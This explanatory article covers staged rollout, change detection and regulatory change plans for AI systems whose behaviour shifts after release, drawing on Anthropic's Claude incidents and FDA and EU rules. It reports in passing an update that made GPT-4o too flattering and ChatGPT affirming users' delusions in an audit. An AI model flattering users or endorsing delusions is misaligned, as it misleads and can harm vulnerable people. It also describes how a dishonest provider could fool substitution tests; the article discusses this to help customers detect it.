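# Staged rollout and rollback for AI systems that change after deployment

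## How software is released in stages, and how AI systems change after release

In a staged rollout, a company releases a new version of its software to a small share of users, checks how it performs, and decides at each step whether to release it to more. If the new version does worse than the old one, the company goes back to the old one, which engineers call rollback. Staged rollout is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), in which software engineers run large computer services and automate work that administrators would otherwise do by hand. SRE began at Google in 2003 with a team of seven engineers, and Google's handbooks are still the standard account of it.

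Teams release software cautiously because changes to live systems cause most outages, roughly 70% according to Google's *Introduction* to the subject. It recommends releasing changes progressively, detecting problems quickly and accurately, and rolling back safely, with as much of this as possible automated because people get tired.

### Canaries and error budgets

The small share of users or traffic that gets the new version first, for a limited time, is the canary, after the birds that miners carried underground to warn them of gas. Everyone else stays on the current version and forms the control. Google's *Canarying Releases* works through a simple case. A new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. Released to everyone at once, it fails 20% of all requests. Released to 5% of traffic, with the other 95% on a version that works, it fails

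0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0% = 1%

of all requests. The canary has cut the damage to a twentieth, but it has also hidden it. An engineer who watches the error rate of the whole service sees about 1%, which can pass for ordinary noise. Only when the monitoring splits the figures by version does the defect become obvious, at 20% in the canary and almost nothing in the control.

The two groups have to run at the same time. If an engineer replaces the old version outright and compares the service before and after, any difference may arise because people use the service differently on weekdays and weekends.

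In SRE, a service level objective is a target for how well a service must perform, and an error budget is the amount of failure the target allows, or one minus the target. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99%, which can fail 250 requests a day and still meet its target. If requests to this service arrive evenly, a full release of the defective version described above would use up the day's 250 errors in about 43 seconds. A 5% canary would take a little over 14 minutes, which is long enough for an automatic check to detect the problem and respond.

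Google usually sets the budget quarterly. Developers may keep releasing while some of it remains, and they slow down or stop when it is nearly gone. The budget therefore also settles the long-standing dispute between people who want to ship features and people who are on call at night. More than two decades later, *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on AI in operations by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, still describes service level objectives and error budgets as the industry standard.

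### What the method takes for granted

Staged rollout works because four things are roughly true of ordinary software.

1. *A version stays fixed while engineers test it.* Google asks for reproducible builds, meaning that the same source code built last week and this week should produce the same program. Whatever the canary users had on Tuesday is what everybody gets on Friday.
2. *Failures show quickly.* Google's account assumes that the service handles a request within a few seconds, far less than the life of the canary. For slower work, such as encoding video, the canary has to last at least as long as one complete job.
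3. *The two groups do not affect each other.* Otherwise the control is no longer a picture of life without the change.
4. *Going back restores the earlier situation.* Where a company keeps the old and new versions running side by side, a rollback consists of pointing the traffic at the old one again, which Google calls "a trivial reversal of the router change".

None of the four is completely true, even for a web shop. Canary and control often share databases and networks. Google also describes a subtler way the canary can affect the control, in which the canary's response changes a client's next request and that request goes to the control. Google therefore advises engineers to check the service against absolute targets as well as against the control, in case both groups get worse together.

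The assumption that rolling back undoes a failure doesn't always hold either. The arithmetic in *Canarying Releases* covers availability and, as a footnote acknowledges, leaves out incidents such as a data leak. *Embracing Risk* makes the same point with a contacts application in which one fault stops profile pictures from loading and another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The two faults may produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider taking the entire service down for the second.

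Still, for most software these are exceptions that engineers can name in advance, whereas with AI systems they come up routinely.

### How an AI system's behaviour changes

In a conventional program, the code determines the behaviour. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes an AI system's behaviour as a function of six things: the code, the data, the rules that turn raw data into inputs, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the prompt, and the environment in which the system runs. An engineer who wants to reproduce what the system did last month needs all six as they were then.

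Even a fixed version of a language model can give different answers to the same question. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that AI outputs typically vary under identical input conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which repeated answers from a single model version disagreed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. So a "fixed version" of a language model can only mean a fixed spread of answers, and a canary has to show a difference larger than this variation.

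#### Developer updates

The most familiar change is an update, in which the developer trains or adjusts the model and replaces the old version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. Staged rollout suits such updates well, as long as the same company changes the model and runs the rollout.

Many businesses rent a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and request it by name. The provider can replace the model and keep the name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. With conventional software, a company tests a new version of another company's component and chooses when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted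 language models break this arrangement, because the provider can change the weights or the safety policies while the address stays the same.

A travel company might give a new booking assistant to 5% of its customers. Halfway through the trial, the provider replaces the model underneath both the new assistant (the canary) and the old one (the control). Because both change together, the comparison between them may look normal even though the assistant being tested has changed since the first day. If the company then rolls back its own software, this does not restore the old model. The update weakens the assumptions that the version under test stays fixed and that rolling back restores the earlier situation. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or versioned model names, and a customer who requests one of those avoids at least the replacements that providers make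 openly.

The swaps can change behaviour a good deal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT by having a second model play a user caught up in conspiracy theories, mania or delusions. Each conversation ran for twenty turns, and graders marked every reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and bad behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true. When the team tested the same API endpoint again two months later, the behaviour had completely reversed. Outsiders can't tell whether a change like this comes from a new model or from something around the model.

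#### Changed prompts and serving software

Operators can change an AI system without changing the model's weights. They can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. They can also adjust the filters that block certain answers, or the routing that determines which model handles a request. Just telling a medical assistant to keep its answers short could make it leave out warnings.

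A host may also reduce the numerical precision of a model's calculations to save money, and this change is even less visible. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One hosting company, Together AI, states that it serves the model in a compressed format called MXFP4, while another, Groq, does not disclose the precision it uses.

The best count of how often AI systems change after release comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which repeatedly asked models for a single word and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the candidates. A shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the API has changed. The paper checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, with no detected change on the other 85% or so. Of the 37 suspected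 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep, and which a customer might reasonably expect to stay the same. Two of the hosts declined to give details when asked, though one of them, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly.

The assumption that a version is fixed is again hard to maintain, because a version number that names only the model stays correct even when the system's behaviour changes.

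#### Online learning

Some AI systems continue training after release. In online learning, the developer repeatedly updates a deployed model using data from its use. For example, a tool that suggests code can learn from which suggestions programmers accept. The coding tool Cursor has released models retrained this way within hours of collecting users' reactions.

When a model keeps changing after release, the version under test may have been replaced by the time the test ends. A two-day canary test of a model that changes every few hours measures a series of versions, and everyone then gets the next version, which no user has tried. If the developer trains on data pooled from all users, the test groups are also no longer fully separate, because canary users' reactions to the new version help train the model that the control group will get. An unwanted behavior learned from a canary group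 of 5% of users can then reach the other 95% without anyone deciding to expand the rollout.

#### Stored memory

An assistant with memory keeps notes about a user and reads them in later conversations. Suppose a new version misinterprets a remark and records that a user is allergic to penicillin. The company notices that the version makes such mistakes and rolls it back. The rollback restores the old version but does not remove the note, so the old version still bases its advice on the false allergy.

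Memory also carries effects between groups whenever a user, or a team that shares an assistant, uses both versions. Google described the same problem for two consecutive requests, but with memory the requests can be months apart. In their audit, Kirgis and colleagues ran every conversation in ChatGPT's temporary mode so that one would not affect the next.

#### Population shift

The remaining changes happen without anyone modifying the system. Population shift is a change in who uses a system or what they ask. In the usual notation, X is the input and Y is the right answer; P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes which answer is right for a given input. In a population shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that uses socio-economic data to make predictions about its customers while the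 make-up of its customer base slowly changes.

A chatbot's overall error rate can rise because people ask it different questions, even if it answers each kind of question as well as before. Suppose it gives bad answers to 1% of questions about work and 5% of personal questions. With an even mix, 3% of its answers are bad. If personal questions grow to 70% of the total, the figure rises to 3.8%. Such a shift is realistic. In OpenAI's September 2025 analysis, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT was outside work, and that share had risen quickly over the previous year. Some errors also matter more than others. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues said that having children, elder care or doctors among the users "changes the stakes".

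When a canary and a control run at the same time with randomly assigned users, a change in the mix of users affects both, so the comparison between them remains valid. The change does make it less safe to assume that failures will appear quickly. A version can pass a sound trial in March and fail for people who start using it in September, long after the canary has ended. Rolling back in September would restore the old software but not the mix of users from March.

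#### Concept drift

In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P(Y|X) changes even if P(X) does not. For example, the correct answer to "Who leads this country?" can change after an election. In medicine, a revised treatment guideline can make last year's correct recommendation wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on how to monitor medical devices that use AI, mentions changed clinical guidelines among the influences on how such systems behave in practice.

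Sources define concept drift differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models what students know, uses the term only for a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an answer given an input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey of the field, uses it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, and the FDA uses data drift, concept drift and model drift as synonyms. The narrow sense is more useful for release decisions because it separates changes that make some of a model's old answers wrong from a population shift, a change in the inputs alone, after which the model can still answer every question correctly.

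Concept drift weakens the assumption that failures show quickly. A server error is visible at once, but an outdated medical recommendation looks just like a current one until somebody checks it or a patient fares badly. Rao and colleagues report that once a system is in use, evidence of the right answer is often late, expensive or missing. In Alenezi's terms, a configuration that once met its specification can later fall outside it even though no part of the configuration has changed. Rollback then offers little help, because the previous version generally learned from even older data.

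## Recording everything that can change the system's behaviour

An operator can only roll back to a version it has on record. For ordinary software, that record can be a hash, a short string of characters computed from the program's contents. Any copy with the same hash is the same program. For an AI system, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) is not enough, because it leaves out most of what operators change from week to week.

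In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Restoring the February model weights in March would not have fixed the problem, because the weights had not changed.

A model's name identifies even less than its weights do. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a name stable, over some period or group of users, if every request made under it reaches the same configuration. In Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, a commit hash always refers to the same files, while a branch name moves to the newest work. Many model names behave like branch names. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6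 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode but not in its Work and Codex products, so one name covered two versions.

Unstable names also make investigations harder. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

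### The release record

A release record should let someone who was not there rebuild the system. It needs at least the following entries.

| What to record | How to save it | Can the operator restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the files, with their hash | Yes, if the operator holds the files; a customer who rents the model does not |
| System prompt | The full text, with the date and author of every edit | Yes, exactly and within minutes |
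| Reasoning-effort default | The value the product sends with each request | Yes, though users who chose their own setting keep it |
| Memory and its format | A dated copy of the notes, their layout, and the code that reads and trims them | Layout and code, yes; the notes only in part |
| Tools and permissions | A list of tools with versions, descriptions and access rights | Its own tools, yes; outside services change when their owners decide |
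| Routing | The rules, and a log of which configuration served each request | The rules, yes; open conversations may stay on the wrong server |
| Sampling settings | The numbers themselves | Yes |
| Serving software and hardware | A packaged copy of the software, with compiler version, compiler flags, numerical precision and chip type | Software, yes; hardware only while the operator still has it |

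Ristea and Mavroudis also include the filters that catch misuse and the pipeline that retrieves documents for the model. An operator can save filters much as it saves weights and prompts. A document index is more like memory, because its contents keep changing. If a model keeps learning from its users, the entry for weights has to point to a copy saved at a specific time.

The system prompt is the easiest item to save, restore and change. Three times in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. The record should therefore show what each edit was and who made it.

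Reasoning effort sets how long a model works through a problem before it answers. Operators can easily overlook it because it looks like a user preference, but without it a reader cannot tell which version of the system a test score describes. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists three models and six effort levels under the name GPT-5.6, which makes eighteen combinations before counting the product and speed modes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's test results, gives a curve across effort levels instead of a single score.

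Sampling settings control how the software picks words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives each candidate token *i* a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The lower the temperature, T, the more often the software picks the token with the highest score. Top-p sampling also limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic.

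Even with a complete record, operators can restore only the earlier distribution of answers, not their exact wording. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that the calculations vary slightly with the chip that handles a request and the other requests processed in the same batch.

The operator should group the eight entries under one identifier and log it with every request. Otherwise, an engineer may know which configurations were running on a given day but not which one produced a particular bad answer. Anthropic had this problem in both incidents below.

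### Claude Code in March and April 2026

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7.

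On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users hit their usage limits sooner, because every shortened request missed the cache that makes repeated text cheaper to process. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

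On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The same day, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made Claude's coding worse, including on older models. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

The trade publication InfoQ (2026) writes that Anthropic's evaluations and its staff's own use of the product caught none of the three. This is not quite right for the effort change, because the evaluations did measure a small loss, which Anthropic found acceptable but its users did not.

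The idle-session bug is a better example of a failure in testing. It got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by staff. It appeared only in sessions left for an hour and then resumed, which few tests imitate. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to find. One was a message-queuing experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

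Many Anthropic staff were using a build for testing new features, and the company has since promised that more of them will use the exact public build. Staff use tests the public product only if the two builds have the same release record, or if someone has reviewed the differences and judged them harmless.

Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for several weeks and seen no drop in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method known as ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Ablation was especially useful because the length limit and Opus 4.7 had arrived on the same day, so engineers could not compare Opus 4.7 before and after the change. By keeping the model fixed and changing one line, they could separate the effect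 of the line from that of the new model.

The method works only if the operator has recorded the full prompt, because whether a line is harmful can depend on the rest of the prompt. It also fails to identify the cause when two lines each produce the same harm, since removing only one of them brings no improvement.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence.

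### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the earlier incident, which involved three overlapping faults deeper in the system, in the software that runs the models. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three.

#### Misrouted requests

On August 5, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

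The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages would probably go there too. Suppose that 1,000 people each send 50 messages in one conversation, and 0.8% of all the messages reach a wrong server. If each message were routed independently, about 330 people would be affected, most of them only once. If the first message decided the route for the whole conversation, 8 people would be affected, all 50 times. The average error rate would be the same, but those 8 people would probably conclude that the model had become worse, while the other 992 would see no problem.

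#### Corrupted output

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

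#### A compiler fault

The third fault had a longer history. Claude's software computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the software into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could then identify different ones, and sometimes the most probable token was left out altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

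In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this part of the software to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

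Anthropic rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It later replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. The weights were the same throughout. A record of the working version would have needed to include the sampling code, the compiler and its flags, the type of chip and, ideally, a note on why the workaround existed.

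#### Why the evaluations stayed quiet

Anthropic says its engineers run benchmarks and safety evaluations, make spot checks and deploy to small "canary" groups first. None of these steps revealed a problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the task still ends in a correct answer and the evaluation counts it as a success. It also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations.

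Random variation in test scores could hide a fault of this size. On a test of 500 questions that a model answers correctly 80% of the time, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points (one standard error) from one run to the next. If misrouted answers were wrong 10 percentage points more often than normal ones, the score would fall by 0.08 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted and by 1.6 points with 16% misrouted, both less than one standard error.

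Where the evaluations ran also mattered, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server does not go through the production routing. Anthropic has therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Its privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. This delay seems acceptable for the sake of privacy, but the limits make a log of configurations more valuable, since engineers can search it without reading what anyone wrote. Users did much of the detecting, and *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident page, thanks them for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

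### Why overlapping changes look like random decline

In both incidents the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The dates from 2026 show how this can happen with three quite definite causes.

Three hypothetical users of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 would notice problems at different times. Ana keeps the default settings and works without long breaks. Her assistant gets worse on March 4 and recovers on April 7. Ben has set the effort to high and leaves his session open over lunch. He notices nothing until March 26, and his assistant recovers after April 10. Chloe also chose high effort but starts a new session each time, and she sees no problem until April 16. In late March, Ana would say that the trouble began weeks ago, Ben that it began that week, and Chloe that there was none. None of the three changes is in force between April 10 and April 16, so anyone who concludes then that the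 trouble is over will be wrong within days.

Averaging over all users makes the separate changes even harder to tell apart. Each one moves the average a little, at a different time and for a different share of traffic, so together they look like a slow, uneven decline. In 2025 the faults also differed by chip and by cloud service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer using Google's service could honestly report that nothing was wrong.

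People then come up with their own explanations. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation in 2025 that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the models. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

Canary analysis splits figures by version so that an overall average doesn't hide a problem in one of them. The same method works here if the operator knows which split to make. With an identifier in every request log, an engineer can group complaints by effort level, server pool or whether the session had been idle, and see where they are concentrated. Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect user reports with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, it did not immediately link them to the traffic change made that day.

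### What customers can check from outside

A business that rents a model can keep a full record of its own prompts, tools and settings, but it has to rely on version names and tests to track changes to the parts the provider controls.

A team should start by pinning the model, which means requesting it by a dated or versioned name. The hosting company can still redirect that name to another model. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for one named version of a Mistral model to a different, larger model. It announced the change in its public changelog, which customers should read.

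A pinned version's name also gives little information about the system that runs it. OpenAI has returned some answers with a label, system_fingerprint, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Each of the four pinned versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different labels.

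The number of labels probably overstates how much the models' behaviour changed. One of those pinned versions, GPT-4o from August 2024, returned 129 labels in the two months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* had tracked the same version from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its output. The periods differ, so each label could still mark a real change in behaviour, but more likely many labels reflect server details that have little effect on answers. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the label means and now marks it as deprecated. A customer who raised an alarm at every new label would be raising alarms constantly.

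#### Testing for a change

The customer can measure behaviour more directly by sending the same test prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers with a set collected earlier. That first set has to exist before anything goes wrong.

The cheapest method is the one-word check from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which uses only the letter "x" as its prompt. For each candidate token, the software calculates the difference between the average log probabilities in an earlier and a later period. It then shuffles all the samples into two random groups many times and counts how often chance produces an average difference as large as the real one. If this is rare, something has changed. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking once an hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating a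 100-question algebra test. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the output text alone. The method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. The temperature formula above shows why such prompts are sensitive. If a small change to the model puts one token's score ahead by 0.01, then at a temperature of 1 that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a difference to notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%, so a prompt that used to produce either token now almost always produces the same one.

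To find these prompts, the software sends many short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each one 50 times as a reference, then three times at each check. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including the redirected Mistral model. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The method fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token. In a wider search, about a fifth of the 131 endpoints yielded no suitable prompt.

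These prompts have to be found separately for each model, and perhaps again after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint, and its statistical test lets customers check the results as often as they like. With open-weight models, anyone can also run a trusted copy for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this to check whether a host serves the model it advertises.

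*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could try to fool the test by recognising test questions and sending them to the real model, or by mixing answers from the real model and a substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* takes such providers into account, and its test detected substitution more reliably than earlier methods when a compressed version of the model answered only some of the requests. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts private and changing them over time. They also discuss a stronger remedy called attestation, in which secure hardware signs each answer together with a proof of the configuration that produced it. For most purposes, this would show whether the provider had substituted the model, but it needs the provider's cooperation and equipment that providers do not yet have at scale.

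#### Testing whether the change matters

A change detector cannot show whether a change is for the worse, or what caused it. To find out, the customer needs a second set of prompts, drawn from its own work, whose answers it knows how to judge. It can run these prompts when the detector raises an alarm, and also on a schedule, because a cheap detector can miss faults that affect few requests. A customer that sent one test request an hour in early August 2025 would have reached one of Anthropic's misconfigured servers about once every five days.

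The customer should also run these prompts through the same product that its staff use. In the spring of 2026, the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and Anthropic's API was unaffected. A company that used Claude Code but sent its test prompts to the API would have seen normal results throughout. To catch the idle-session bug, it would have had to start a task in Claude Code, leave it for more than an hour and then continue.

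## Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

A change plan is a document, written before launch, that lists the changes a company expects to make to a system, the tests each change must pass, and the people who can approve or stop it. A company that decides these things case by case is likely to judge an update less strictly once engineers have spent a month on it and customers are waiting for it.

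The most developed approach comes from medicine. In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to change a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. This slows updates to software that improves through retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

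### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts that a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts. The update removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group (2025) in the trade newsletter *RA/QA News Roll*.

The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether software or a person will implement them, and whether every device will get the same change or some hospitals will get their own version.

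The *modification protocol* describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark in advance, and a change that fails for reasons connected with the plan is not released. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the previous version and the original, because small losses that are each acceptable can add up to a large one. Developers must not see the test data. The FDA also asks how manufacturers that reuse a test set will stop developers from gradually learning what is in it.

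The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Combinations matter for language models too. For example, assessing Claude Code's length limit alone might have missed the harm it did in combination with other prompt changes.

The FDA suggests a table that links every planned change to its data, training, testing and update methods, so a change with no test is easy to spot. An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance itself is not binding. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

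### Where a planned change becomes a new product

A planned change has to keep the device within its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies, within a margin fixed in advance. The retrained model passes, and the manufacturer releases the update. In a variation, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's approved uses, the manufacturer has to apply again because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

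Another device analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. The manufacturer may add new smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but it must file a new application before switching to heat-sensing cameras or offering the software directly to patients. Offering it to patients might need very little new code but would bring risks the plan does not address, so the amount of code changed is a poor guide to whether the result is a new product.

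A manufacturer can also break its plan while making a change that the plan lists. In a third example, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it must submit a new application.

### Automatic updates and rollback

The FDA accepts in principle that software may install updates automatically, including through continuous learning, but it says only that it "will consider" plans for such updates. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go and recommends that they talk to the agency early.

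It offers even less on rollback. In the 2024 text, one question in a long appendix is whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. The FDA does not suggest what should trigger the return, how quickly it should happen or who should decide. Some of its other questions are more searching, such as whether users can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer will rerun past patients' data on the new model and tell those patients if the result would have been different in a way that matters for their care.

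### How manufacturers have used these plans

Most AI devices do not have a change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance only in December of that year, so the share may have risen since. There were more than 1,247 authorised AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

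These figures count plans, and a manufacturer may never have used its plan. One documented use is an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the manufacturer made the update under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The manufacturer also had to check that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one for any of the patient subgroups.

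Fibresolve is close to an ideal case for a change plan because it answers one question about one disease and its model stays fixed between updates. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so American experience with these plans includes nothing like a chatbot. The idea is still spreading, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for other regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

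### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring. Before selling one, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

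Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to the system "and its performance" do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. On a natural reading, a provider that plans to retrain its model every week on user data has to describe both the retraining and how the system's performance may change as a result.

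Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the careers of the people a company hired on its advice. If it wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the company doesn't hire them, so the tool never gets the evidence that would correct it.

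After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. Under Article 26, a business that uses the system must suspend its use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 25, a business takes on the provider's duties if, for example, it turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool that ranks job applicants.

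None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). So no provider has yet had to find out how precisely an assessor will want it to describe future changes.

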